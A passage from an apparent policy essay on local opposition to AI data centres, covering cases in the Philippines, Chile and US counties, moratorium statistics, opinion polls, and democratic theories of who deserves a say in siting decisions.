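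The government has therefore left the community's claim undecided for more than 30 years, and its agency now cites the lack of a title against the community. Although the pending application does not prove that the land is ancestral domain, it is a good reason for the commission to investigate before the BCDA moves anyone, especially since the 1997 Act also covers untitled land.

The BCDA has also consulted provincial officials, clergy, academics and others. Orejas reported in *Host town seeks more info on Pax Silica* that even the mayor of Capas, Roseller Rodriguez, had to write to the agency asking it to "enlighten" the town about the project. Cabato (2026) reported in *BCDA, Capas LGU seek balanced approach for Pax Silica* that the two sides agreed in early August to continue consultations. Eight days later, officials told the Senate they had not finished consulting the affected communities.

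The agency can listen to objections at these meetings and then go ahead, so they are not a substitute for consent. Senator Francis Pangilinan has called on the government to obtain free, prior and informed consent. There is little time to do this before the main decisions, because officials expect to sign a framework agreement with the United States by the end of 2026. The US State Department says studies of the hub's effects on the environment and communities will inform its design.

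Farmers who are not Indigenous might also have to move, but they do not have the right to give or refuse consent, even if their families have worked neighbouring fields for just as long. They would have to rely on ordinary property law, negotiation and protest.

### Google's data centre in Cerrillos

Google proposed a data centre costing about $200 million in Cerrillos, in the south-west of Santiago. It already had one in Quilicura, in the north of the city. Chile had been in a severe drought since 2010, and residents who read the environmental application found that the cooling system could draw up to 169 litres of groundwater per second.

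Pumping at that rate all year would take about 5.3 billion litres (4,300 acre-feet), more than the highest estimate for the first phase of Project Blue. Actual use would probably have been much lower, but the application was for the maximum, so residents had good reason to judge the project by that figure.

Some Cerrillos residents formed Mosacat, a group that campaigns over water and land. In a local consultation in late 2019, during mass protests across Chile, more voters opposed Google's planned data centre than supported it. The result was not binding, and the regional environmental authorities approved the project early in 2020. Mosacat kept campaigning, and Google later said it would switch to air cooling.

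Opponents also challenged the approval in Santiago's environmental court. In February 2024 the court partly reversed the permit and told the authorities to reconsider the project's use of water, because they had not properly considered how climate change could affect the aquifer over the life of the data centre. The authorities could still have approved Google's project again after a better assessment.

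In September 2024, Google said it would drop the approved plan and restart the permit process with an air-cooled design. As in Tucson, opposition led to a design that would use far less water. Cerrillos residents influenced the plan more than their non-binding vote alone could have, but it took them about five years.

Chile's government still wanted data centres, and in December 2024 it published a national plan to attract investment and guide companies towards suitable sites. Chile has a reasonable case for hosting them because it has strong sunshine for solar power and good internet connections, and local data centres can give Chileans faster service. Air cooling also meant that Cerrillos could have the investment while giving up less groundwater.

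### Consent compared with review by a court

The Aeta's right to refuse consent, if the government recognised it, would be stronger than anything the residents of Cerrillos had. A community with this right can refuse because it values its burial grounds or does not want to move, without having to show that officials made a mistake. An environmental court, like the courts in the Virginia and Iver cases, normally considers only whether officials followed the law.

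The right to challenge a permit in court is weaker than the Aeta's right to consent, but so far it has achieved more. The court in Santiago could review the permit without first deciding who had historically owned the land, while the Aeta's right depends on recognition by a government that also wants the hub. The right to consent should still apply earlier, before the main decisions. A court usually considers a permit after officials have granted it, when a company may already have spent a lot of money.

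As in the earlier cases, neither right depends on whether a person uses AI. But foreign ownership and use affect the argument about the national interest. At Iver, the British government could say that most of a data centre's benefits would reach people in Britain. Suppose instead that a project produces $100 million in benefits, of which $8 million stays in the host country as wages, tax, rent and better services. If it also causes $10 million of harm there, the world gains $90 million but the host country loses $2 million. Its government could not argue that the national benefit outweighed the local harm unless the foreign companies paid more.

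The Philippine government expects the country to keep much more than that, mainly through jobs. If the forecasts are right, the hub could be worth having even after generous compensation for the people who lose their land. But an offer of 30 pesos per square metre leaves them with most of the loss, so some of the country's poorest people would be subsidising a project for foreign investors.

A similar dispute is under way in Visakhapatnam, India, where Google plans a 1,000 MW AI data centre and the state government has approved more than 6,500 MW of such projects. Residents have protested over land, water, electricity and secrecy, and opponents called for a moratorium at a convention in September 2026.

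## What the cases share and when opposition succeeds

Of the eight cases in the table, only the Digital Gateway ended with the developers giving up completely. Opponents in Tucson and Cerrillos got designs that need much less water, while the campus in Port Washington is going ahead with its tax district intact.

| Case | Main concern | When residents learned of the project | Channel | Who decided | Outcome |
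|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | Rural land | Before the votes, but the county advertised the final hearing badly | Lawsuits, elections | State courts | Rezonings void; developers withdrew |
| Project Blue, Arizona | Water | Details came after the county had rezoned the land | Public meetings | City council, then the county and the state utility regulator | Under construction, with air cooling |
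| xAI, Tennessee and Mississippi | Noise and exhaust | No hearing before the first turbines arrived | Lawsuits, petition | Local and state regulators; courts have still to rule | Permanent gas plant approved; temporary turbines leaving |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Public subsidy | Before the tax district vote, but the city withheld some records | Petition, referendum | Council for this campus, voters for later districts | Campus under construction |
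| Maine, New York and Texas | Electricity bills and the grid | No single project | Bills and executive orders | Governors | Veto in Maine, pause in New York, temporary pause in Texas |
| Iver, England | Green belt and climate | During the planning application | Council, then High Court | National minister | Government admitted an error; developer accepted binding terms |
| New Clark City, Philippines | Displacement | Officials were still consulting them four months after the government joined the scheme | Protest, claim to Indigenous consent | State agency | Unresolved |
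| Cerrillos, Chile | Groundwater | From the environmental application | Local consultation, environmental court | Regional authorities, then the court | Google restarted with an air-cooled design |

### What recurs

In most of these places, officials or companies had made important commitments before residents knew the details. Campaigners in Charlotte, North Carolina, knocked on doors near a data centre already under construction, and one of them said in Thomae's *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (2026) that many residents had never heard of it. Residents of Cerrillos and Iver were better placed, because the developers had to publish an application before anyone could approve the project.

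The projects also offered few permanent jobs. Beale expected 180 at Project Blue, and Southaven's mayor expected a little over 100 from xAI. The Philippine hub is the exception, if it consists mostly of factories. Miklian argues that the shortage of jobs weakens a developer's usual threat to build elsewhere. Officials who want the investment may fear losing it, but residents who expect no work have little reason to care. The argument is more convincing for jobs than for tax revenue, which can pay for a large part of a small county's services.

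Opposition has crossed party lines, as the November ballots showed. In Prince William County, the 2022 vote on the Digital Gateway split by party, but by 2026 the supervisors unanimously declined to defend it. Senators from both parties have sponsored a bill to keep the cost of data centres off household bills.

Opponents have mostly used petitions, hearings, lawsuits and elections. *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed all the council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre. But there has also been violence. In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 shots at the home of a councillor who had supported a $500 million data centre, and a note under the doormat read "no data centers". The same article mentions a firebomb attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attacker had written about AI's danger to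 humanity, so the motive seems to have been opposition to AI itself rather than to a particular data centre.

### Why similar opposition had different results

The most important difference was whether the developer could proceed without the approval that opponents had blocked. The Digital Gateway could not go ahead without a rezoning. Project Blue needed Tucson only for its water, and Beale found a design that did not need the city's water. At Iver, the developers could appeal the council's decision to a minister.

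A developer can also look for a more willing government nearby. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says a Memphis project moved across the state line after opposition, and argues that only a national pause would prevent such moves. That account is slightly misleading, because Colossus 1 stayed in Memphis and only the temporary power supply appeared to move. But for the people living beside the turbines in Southaven, the result was much the same as if the whole project had moved.

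Companies were more willing to change a design than to give up a site. Design changes helped residents who were worried about water, but they do little for people in Iver who do not want the building there at all.

These cases are a poor guide to how often opposition succeeds, because most local disputes never attract national campaigners or reach an appeal court. Counts of local restrictions give a broader picture, but they also have problems.

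### Local moratoriums, and councils that refused them

The National League of Cities, which represents American local governments, found that at least 76 of them had attempted a moratorium or permanent ban on data centres by August 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Most attempts had succeeded, but only three places had adopted permanent bans. Researchers at Georgia Tech had found almost 40 moratoriums in Georgia alone, so the list was far from complete.

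In *Moratorium Nation*, Bommarito (2026) searched about 4,400 documents and identified 222 moratoriums by April 2026, though this total also includes pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. Miklian used a later version of the same data and counted 603 restrictions on data centres by October, including measures other than moratoriums. Governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. The increase is real, but its size is uncertain because the systematic search for restrictions ran from May to July 2026 and may have missed older ones. The compilers also marked 234 of the 603 records for further checking.

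Most moratoriums are pauses while officials write rules, according to E&E News' *Coming to a county near you*. Many would be vulnerable in court. Of the 348 texts Bommarito examined, 59 per cent did not define the use they were restricting, and fewer than a quarter contained the detailed findings that judges expect. Bommarito also lists Virginia and Pennsylvania as states where local governments are not allowed to impose moratoriums. Loudoun County, Virginia, had itself concluded that it could not lawfully impose one, yet it adopted a 12-month pause in November. A developer may have grounds to challenge it, depending on how the county framed the pause.

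Both developers and residents have complained about secrecy. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a lawsuit in which a company alleges that Chatham County's moratorium came out of "closed-door" talks among officials. Residents made the same complaint about the approval in Botetourt County.

Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause development because they doubted they had the legal authority, according to Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026). When Lansing, Michigan, adopted a six-month pause in July, a union representative worried about the economic message, saying it made the city look "unwilling to hear any new ideas", according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

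Aurora, Colorado, refused several times before changing its mind. In August 2026 the council rejected a six-month moratorium by six votes to five, with the mayor breaking the tie, according to Denver7's *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*. The council instead gave itself 35 days to work on development standards while applications continued. This avoids turning away a project that might meet the new standards, but developers may hurry to apply under the old ones.

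The council again rejected a moratorium in October, amid residents' calls of "shame" (Harford, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of ‘shame’*, 2026). Another attempt failed in early November, although a ban on tax incentives for data centres moved forward (Harford, *Aurora data center tax-incentive ban advances amid another failed push*, 2026). Two weeks later the council adopted a moratorium lasting until September 2027 (Harford, *Aurora City Council passes data center moratorium through September 2027*, 2026).

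Vantage, which is building the Port Washington campus, abandoned its Aurora site because of concerns about nearby neighbourhoods. Microsoft is going ahead with another data centre in Aurora despite the city's moratorium, according to Harford's *Microsoft moves forward with data center amid new Aurora moratorium and regulations* (2026).

### When counties adopt restrictions

Miklian's study is the most detailed attempt so far to find out when restrictions appear and what happens afterwards. It matches 2,191 data centre projects with the 603 restrictions that local governments in 445 counties adopted between January 2017 and October 2026. A county counts as having a restriction if any government within it, even a single city or township, has adopted one.

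Of the 445 counties that adopted a restriction, 256 (57.5 per cent) had no recorded project, 147 had one by the month of their first restriction, and 42 had projects that came later or whose dates were unclear. Counties with a project were still more likely to adopt a restriction (about 27 per cent had, compared with 10 per cent of those without one). Counties without projects make up most of the adopters because there are so many more of them. Developers may also have made private enquiries in some of these counties, which would not appear in the data.

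Local governments tended to act soon after a project was announced. Among the counties whose announcement dates Miklian could use, 33 first restrictions came in the month of the announcement or the following five months, and nine came in the six months after that. In each of the first six months, the chance of a first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher than in other counties in the same calendar month, which adds up to roughly one extra county in ten. This is the study's most secure finding, and it fits the usual course of disputes, in which an announcement gives residents something definite to oppose.

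Miklian also tested whether restrictions spread between counties where the same opposition group was active. A group could pass on a draft ordinance or put officials in touch with a council that had already adopted one. After one county adopted a restriction, the monthly chance that a neighbouring county with the same group would adopt its first was an estimated 5.8 percentage points higher for three months. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 1.2 points lower to 12.7 points higher, so the data are also compatible with no increase. The estimate rests on only five restrictions, and the records of where each group was active are weak. When language models checked 100 of these records, they found that the quoted sources fully supported the identification of the group in seven cases and partly supported it in ten.

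Local news seems to have helped people hear about projects. By the month of the announcement, journalists had covered the project in 60 per cent of counties with at least three local outlets, compared with 40 per cent of counties with fewer. In 15 counties the coverage gave the date of an upcoming meeting, typically 12 days ahead, and residents took part in 11 of those counties. But counties with and without early coverage were about equally likely to adopt a restriction over the next five months (11 of 82 and 10 of 82). News coverage may give residents a better chance to take part without changing what the council decides.

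### Whether early restrictions stop construction

Miklian then compared 110 projects with 788 others. The 110 were in counties that adopted a restriction within about six months of the project's announcement. The table's last column adjusts for the month of the announcement and project size.

| Projects | Number | Construction started by October 2026 | Adjusted difference from other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
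| Early restriction, with earlier opposition on record | 71 | 17 (24%) | 1.4 points lower |
| Early restriction, no earlier opposition on record | 39 | 1 (3%) | 20.2 points lower |
| All projects with an early restriction | 110 | 18 (16%) | 7.9 points lower |
| Other projects | 788 | 370 (47%) | – |

Most of the gap between 16 and 47 per cent disappears after the adjustment, so it is not strong evidence that early restrictions work. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026 and had at most ten months to start building them, while many of the other projects had much longer. A data centre announced in August would probably not have been under construction by October, whatever the council did.

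The remaining gap is 7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 16.8 points lower to 2.0 points higher, so the data are compatible with either a substantial effect or none.

Even a clear gap would not prove that the restrictions had caused it. The study counts a project as restricted when a city elsewhere in its county has a moratorium, even though that moratorium does not bind the project. It also includes a project in Independence, Missouri, that the city's pause specifically exempts. Developers had cancelled 24 of the 110 projects, ten of them before there was a restriction. Lansing, too, passed its moratorium three months after the company Deep Green had withdrawn. In Apex, North Carolina, a town official proposed a one-year moratorium only after the developer had dropped the Wake County campus, according to INDY Week's *Apex data center application withdrawn by developer*. In such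 cases the restriction cannot have stopped the project, though the opposition behind it may have helped to do so.

Miklian's abstract claims more than these results support. It says "successful resisters" were most likely to act in the first six months, but the timing analysis measured when counties adopted restrictions, not whether the restrictions stopped any projects. It describes a strong effect on neighbouring counties, although the interval for that estimate includes zero. It also links local media to more successful resistance, although restriction rates were nearly identical with and without coverage. The introduction says early restrictions are more effective than later ones at halting construction, but the main comparison cannot show this because it groups projects with later restrictions together with projects that had none.

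Miklian expected early restrictions to have the largest effect where residents had already organised, but found the opposite. Almost all of the gap in construction came from the 39 projects in counties with no recorded opposition before the restriction. The difference between these and the other 71 projects with early restrictions was 18.8 points (interval 6.7 to 31.1).

One likely reason is that a moratorium often comes too late to stop the project that prompted it. Residents tend to organise once a developer has applied for a permit, but moratoriums usually cover only new applications. In March 2026 Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for data centres of 20 MW or more but let two projects already in the permit process continue. Charlotte's 150-day pause, which followed a campaign against two data centres, did not affect existing projects either. Officials who act before any public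 dispute may have no advanced project to exempt.

The result does not mean that protest is counterproductive. The smaller group contains only 39 projects, and "no recorded opposition" may mean only that the four databases Miklian used missed it. The databases would be more likely to include opposition to a large project that was close to construction, which would produce the same pattern even if protest had no effect. A council that acts without public pressure may also be unusually determined to keep data centres out. The practical lesson is that residents who want to stop a particular data centre need to check that a moratorium will apply to it, because it may cover only later projects.

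### Why people object

In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71 per cent of American adults opposed having a data centre for AI in their area (48 per cent strongly and 23 per cent somewhat), and 27 per cent were in favour (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). A smaller majority, 53 per cent, opposed a nuclear power plant. Majorities in every party group opposed a local data centre, though 56 per cent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 per cent of Republicans.

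In April, Gallup asked a separate online panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher bills. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. Most of the remaining objections were about AI itself. Among supporters, 55 per cent mentioned jobs and only 13 per cent mentioned tax revenue, although tax is usually the larger lasting benefit.

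These answers show what comes to mind first, which may partly reflect what people have seen in the news. Most respondents were reacting to an imaginary data centre, with no information about its size, its cooling system or the tax it would pay. Someone who opposes the idea in a poll might accept a particular project, or oppose it much more strongly after seeing the plans.

Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* used a different method, asking 8,512 adults in January 2026 whether data centres were good or bad for each of five things.

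| Effect on | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 17% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 21% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 22% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% | 17% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% | 27% |

Energy costs rank almost level with the environment in Pew's survey, but came up much less often in Gallup's open question. People may worry about bills when a pollster mentions them, even if bills are not their main objection. Pew did not ask whether respondents would oppose a data centre, so we cannot tell from its figures which of these effects matters most to opponents. A quarter of adults had heard nothing about data centres. Those who had heard a lot were more negative than those who had heard a little, with 67 per cent saying data centres were bad for energy costs, compared with 42 per cent. Learning about data centres may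 make people more critical, or critics may read more about them.

Neither survey included secrecy among its main results, but it was prominent in a study of the discussion site Reddit. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 posts and 102,328 comments, and used a language model to label each post as for, against or neutral. They found about two and a half times as many posts against data centres as in favour. The posts against also drew 8.5 times as many comments. A clustering program then sorted 243 opposing posts by subject:

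- use of water, electricity and other resources: 42.8 per cent
- secrecy and disputed approval processes: 34.2 per cent
- political opposition, including calls for a national pause: 12.8 per cent
- who profits and who pays: 8.2 per cent

The program left the other five posts unsorted.

Reddit users are not a representative sample of the public, and even less so of people who live near data centres. The method may also exaggerate concern about resources, because the researchers told the model to label any post that raised concerns about water or electricity as opposed. The program sorted the model's short explanations of its labels, not the posts themselves. The four groups also overlap, and "electricity" is among the leading words in three of them.

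The model's labels agreed reasonably well with those of human reviewers, scoring 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human reviewers scored 0.79 with each other. The model was much less reliable on supportive posts. Koyama and colleagues could use only 12 of the 96 when they looked for reasons to favour data centres.

The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but it is believable that secrecy was a prominent complaint because this matches what happened in Tucson, Botetourt and Port Washington. Secrecy may be missing from the national surveys because Pew did not ask about it and most of Gallup's respondents had no local project to discuss. People can worry about water before anyone proposes a data centre, but they are unlikely to complain about a confidentiality agreement until their own council has signed one.

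## Whether people who do not use AI have a claim to be heard

In all the earlier cases, people could speak, vote or sue without saying whether they used AI. Some people think AI use should matter. A resident may argue that people who gain nothing from AI should not have to live beside the buildings that run it. A supporter of data centres may answer that people with no use for a technology should not be able to stop others from having it. Both arguments depend on users and non-users wanting different things, which is only partly true.

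### What users and non-users think

Between a fifth and a little over a quarter of American adults do not use AI, depending on how pollsters ask. Verasight's *Most Americans use AI, but oppose building more data centers* (2026) found that 26.5 per cent of 1,000 adults never used it in their daily lives, including 34.3 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and found that 21 per cent had not used AI in the past month. It compared them with light users and with heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day.

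| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |

Non-users were much more pessimistic about AI, even after the researchers allowed for differences in party, age, sex, education, income, race and religion. But they were hardly more opposed to a local data centre. With roughly 280 non-users in the sample, the 64 per cent figure for non-users could be off by about seven points either way, so the small gap may be due to chance.

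Non-users were 21 per cent of respondents, and 64 per cent of them were opposed. They made up about 13 of the 61 percentage points of opposition, so nearly four in five opponents had used AI in the previous month. Opposition had risen by 12 points since the spring, while opinions of AI had barely changed. Many people seem to judge data centres separately from AI.

Reach3 Insights' *What Americans Think About AI and the Data Centers Powering It* appears to contradict this. It found that 43 per cent of AI users supported local data centres, compared with 12 per cent of non-users. Part of the difference may arise because these figures measure support, while the Annenberg survey's breakdown by AI use covers only opposition. A quarter of the people in the Annenberg survey neither supported nor opposed a data centre, so non-users could be much less likely than users to support one but only slightly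 more likely to oppose one.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because only 14 per cent of Annenberg's sample supported a local data centre. Even if every supporter used AI, at most about 18 per cent of users were in favour, far below Reach3's 43 per cent. Reach3 surveyed only postal areas that had large data centres or might get them, where opinion may be different. Among its respondents, men were twice as likely as women to be supportive, and people aged 25 to 44 were both the heaviest users of AI and the strongest supporters, so some of the apparent effect of using AI may be due to age and sex.

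Annenberg's survey is the better guide to national opinion. Reach3, a commercial research firm, gives no sample size or dates in its summary, and it offers its services to companies that invest in AI infrastructure. Its result still gives reason to suspect that AI use matters more where people have a real project to consider. But even a large difference in opinion between people who use AI and people who don't would not show whose opinion should count.

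### Four kinds of non-user

People have different reasons for not using a technology. Sally Wyatt, who studies technology and society, and her colleagues divided internet non-users into four groups. The same categories appear in *Non-user*, a glossary entry by Sweidan and Ejercito (2022), and they fit AI well.

| | By choice | Not by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never used it | Resisters | Excluded |
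| Used it and stopped | Rejecters | Expelled |

A resister might be a writer who has always refused to use a chatbot, and a rejecter might be one who tried it and disliked the results. Someone with no reliable internet connection counts as excluded, and someone who used AI through an employer and lost access along with the job counts as expelled.

Excluded and expelled people can fairly complain that they bear the burdens of a data centre without being able to share in what it produces, though they may want more data centres if that would make AI cheaper. Resisters and rejecters have a weaker complaint about missing out, because they could use AI if they wanted to. But none of the four groups chose to be exposed to a data centre's noise and exhaust.

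People who give up a technology are still affected by other people's use of it. Wyatt gave the example of cars in *They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach* (2000). Wyatt could afford a car but chose not to have one, and still had to breathe the exhaust, watch out for traffic and wait for buses that cars slowed down.

Not using AI can also be a political act. Sweidan and Ejercito describe organised boycotts as a collective form of voluntary non-use, in which some people give up a product completely and others only partly or for a while. A boycott can show how seriously people take an objection to AI, but it does not give a boycotter who lives far away a stronger claim to be heard about a particular site.

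### Whether anyone is untouched by AI

People who avoid chatbots still have to deal with AI. Employers use it to screen job applicants, lenders to decide on credit and governments to administer welfare, according to *Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a public "right to AI". It also influences medical diagnosis. One man told Reach3 Insights, "I don't have a choice on AI being around."

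People who do not use AI can also benefit from it indirectly. A patient may get an earlier diagnosis because a hospital used AI to read a scan, and a retired person may get help with a form from a relative who asked a chatbot. It would be hard to find someone in a rich country who never uses AI, never has it used on them, and gains nothing from other people's use of it.

People who do not use AI themselves can still be affected when employers and hospitals use it. This makes it harder for them to say they get nothing from AI, but it gives them a stronger claim to influence that use. Any indirect benefits are a weak reason for them to accept a particular data centre nearby, because a hospital will probably use the same software whether the computers are in their county or another.

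### Everyone the decision affects

Any rule about who should decide faces what political theorists call the boundary problem. People cannot vote on who should be allowed to vote without first knowing who can take part in that vote. They need a principle that does not depend on a vote, and the most popular is the all-affected principle. In Fung and Gray's version (*The All-Affected Principle*, 2024), you should be able to influence any collective decision that affects you. A neighbour who would lose sleep because of a data centre therefore qualifies, whether or not they use AI.

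The difficulty is that the principle may include almost everybody. If a county approves a data centre, the neighbours will hear the noise, but if it refuses, the developer may go to another county and disturb people there. Nobody can know which group the decision will affect until the county has made it, so to be safe the county would have to include everyone whom any outcome could affect.

*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) concludes from this reasoning that virtually everyone should have a vote on virtually everything. Where that is impractical, it suggests compensating the people who have no vote. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this broad reading is the only coherent one, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of setting a boundary on who gets a vote.

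One reply is to limit the principle to decisions that significantly affect a person's life, as Warren (2017) does in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*. That would include a neighbour kept awake by a data centre and exclude a distant user whose chatbot answers a fraction of a second more slowly. Somebody still has to decide what counts as significant, but courts make similar judgements when they decide whether a neighbour can sue.

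Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, suggests that ideally anyone could vote, but there would still be limits on what they could vote about. On this approach, someone on another continent might have a say on global emissions but not on the height of a building in Iver.

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, argued that if somebody already has the right to make a decision, its effects on others do not entitle them to share in making it. In one of his examples in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. In another, an owner lends a bus to a group for a year. The group has come to depend on the bus by the time the owner returns, but that gives it no right to a say in what happens to the bus next.

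A landowner could use this argument to say that the neighbours have no more right to vote on the data centre than the suitors have to vote on the marriage. But Nozick made an exception for actions that violate other people's rights. Exhaust in someone's lungs or noise in their bedroom could fall under that exception, while a spoiled view probably would not. Even if the exception applied, the neighbour would have a right to protection from the harm rather than a right to vote on the project.

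The comparison with marriage depends on whether the landowner has a right to build in the first place. The woman does not need anyone's permission to refuse a suitor, but the Digital Gateway's landowners needed a rezoning, and a developer may also want a tax reduction or new power lines that other customers help pay for. These are public decisions, so the public can fairly expect a part in them. Nozick thought only a minimal state was justified, and would probably have objected to the zoning rules. People who accept that a community may control land use have less reason to accept the comparison.

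*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* adds the criticism that arguments from the principle do not properly specify what is wrong with affecting someone. The harm from a data centre is usually easy to specify. People can argue about lost sleep or higher bills without relying on the vaguer idea of being affected.

### Everyone the decision binds

The all-subjected principle holds that people who must obey a decision should have a say in it, because a government can fine or imprison them if they disobey. It is narrower than the all-affected principle, since many decisions affect people without requiring anything of them.

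Taken literally, the principle that people should have a say in the laws they must obey would give neighbours no say in a rezoning, although they would live with the noise. The ordinance changes what the landowner may build, but it does not order the neighbours to do anything. Most people who favour the principle mean it more broadly: everyone who has to obey the county's laws should have a part in making them. On that reading, all adult residents qualify, whether or not they use AI.

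Its main weakness is that it leaves out people who live just across a boundary. Lynde Uihlein, for example, lived near the campus but could not vote in Port Washington's referendum. A supporter could reply that a larger authority, such as the state, should decide such cases because its laws bind people on both sides of the boundary.

The all-subjected principle may also extend the vote much further than its supporters expect. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that governments claim the power to punish foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism abroad. Under the principle, those foreigners would seem to deserve a vote on the laws concerned. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude in *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024) that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties. They suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle, since having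 to obey a law is one way of being affected by it.

### A say in proportion to one's stake

Under the two previous principles, a person either has a say or does not. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose a sliding scale: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to their interests, judged by how well their life goes and not only by money. Strong feelings alone do not give someone a stake. People with equal stakes get equal votes, and those with no stake get no formal say.

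They argue that equal votes can be disrespectful when stakes are very unequal, because people with little to lose can overrule people with a lot to lose. The table shows how this could happen in a town of 1,000 voters, with gains and losses in imaginary units of well-being.

| Group | People | Effect of the data centre on each | Votes if everyone in town has one | Votes weighted by stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
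| Residents near the site | 100 | Lose 10 | 100 against | 1,000 against |
| Other residents | 900 | Gain 1 | 900 for | 900 for |
| Distant AI users | 2,000 | Gain 0.1 | None | 200 for |

If each resident has one vote, the town approves the data centre by 900 to 100, although its residents lose more in total than they gain. If the town weights its residents' votes by their stakes, it refuses by 1,000 to 900. But if it also counts the distant users, the vote favours the data centre by 1,100 to 1,000. The principle gives each neighbour much more power than each distant user, but enough tiny stakes can still outweigh a few big ones.

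Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove the general result. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare if the town builds the data centre, and I(y) how well they fare if it does not. Each person's vote has the weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, where f is a function that can count a gain or loss for more when the person is badly off. If everyone votes for the option better for them, the option that wins the weighted vote has the higher total of f(I). In the example, f makes no adjustment, so one unit counts the same for everyone. If the people near the site were poor, a different f could give their losses enough extra weight to defeat the project, even if the distant users also voted.

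Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that voting is still useful when officials know everyone's stake, because officials may know how large a person's stake is without knowing which option that person prefers. Two families beside the Digital Gateway could both have had a great deal at stake, even if one wanted to sell its land and the other wanted to keep its view.

Measuring stakes is a more serious problem. Goodin warns that people will exaggerate their stakes if bigger ones earn more votes. He prefers to give each person one vote for representatives who decide many issues, since someone with little at stake in one decision will have more in another and the differences should roughly even out. That argument works for a county board but less well for a referendum on one data centre, where there are no other decisions to offset the neighbours' larger stake.

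Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle* (2020), discuss another scheme, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and chooses how to divide it among decisions. A neighbour could use most of theirs on the data centre and have little left for the school budget. Nobody would need to measure the neighbour's stake, but people would have to know roughly which decisions were coming. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not expect anyone to apply their principle exactly. Rough rules, such as leaving local decisions to local people, already follow it to some extent.

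### Members of the territory

Most democracies give a vote to adult citizens who live in a particular area. Song (2012) defends territorial boundaries against the all-affected and all-subjected principles, which she thinks neglect the conditions that democracy needs. People have to be able to treat each other as political equals, which is difficult if a different group forms for every decision. A county electorate is at least stable, and its members know which officials to hold responsible.

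The obvious objection is that boundaries are often historical accidents, and noise crosses them. Goodin calls nearness a "proxy" for what matters, which is how often, how deeply and how certainly people affect one another. He argues that it used to be a good proxy, but people can now strongly affect others who live far away.

Data centres provide evidence for both sides of this argument. How close people live to a data centre is an excellent guide to whether they will hear its fans, but a poor guide to whether their electricity bills will rise and almost no guide to whether they will lose their jobs to AI. Goodin himself would leave purely local matters to local voters and add higher levels of government to decide the rest.

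Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues that where a decision applies, who takes part in it and which issues they may decide need to be settled together. A county's residents may be the right people to decide on building heights and noise limits, but not on how a utility with customers in 20 counties shares out its costs. Who should have a say can therefore differ between parts of the same project.

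### People who use it or pay for it

Some people think those who use or pay for a service should have a say. Of these principles, only this one treats AI use as important. It has an old and unattractive precedent in laws that let only property owners vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that people defended those laws partly by arguing that political decisions concerned only taxpayers.

The case for giving a say to those who pay is fairly strong when the decision is about payment, as when a state commission sets electricity rates. But if payment also gave people power over other decisions, the most power would go to the largest customer, which could be the data centre itself.

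The case for users is weaker. They have an interest in reliable AI, which a fair decision should take into account, but Nozick's bus example is a good reply to the claim that using something gives a person a right to control it. Users also have less need than neighbours for a formal part in the decision, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey call "voice", because they can more easily exert influence by leaving, which they call "exit". Someone who dislikes an AI company can cancel a subscription in a few minutes, while a neighbour who dislikes its data centre may have to sell a house, perhaps for less than it was worth before.

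### The principles applied to five people

Suppose a county must decide whether to rezone a farm for a 200 MW data centre. Two neighbours live 400 metres away, and one uses AI every day while the other never does. A third person lives in another state and uses AI every day. A fourth lives 50 kilometres away in a different county, does not use AI, and buys electricity from the utility that would serve the site. The landowner lives in the county, does not use AI, and hopes to sell. The neighbours and the landowner are also customers of the utility.

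| Principle | Neighbour who never uses AI | Neighbour who uses AI daily | Distant daily user | Ratepayer 50 km away | Landowner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-affected | Yes | Yes | Only on the broadest version | Yes, if bills rise noticeably | Yes |
| All-subjected (must obey the county's laws) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
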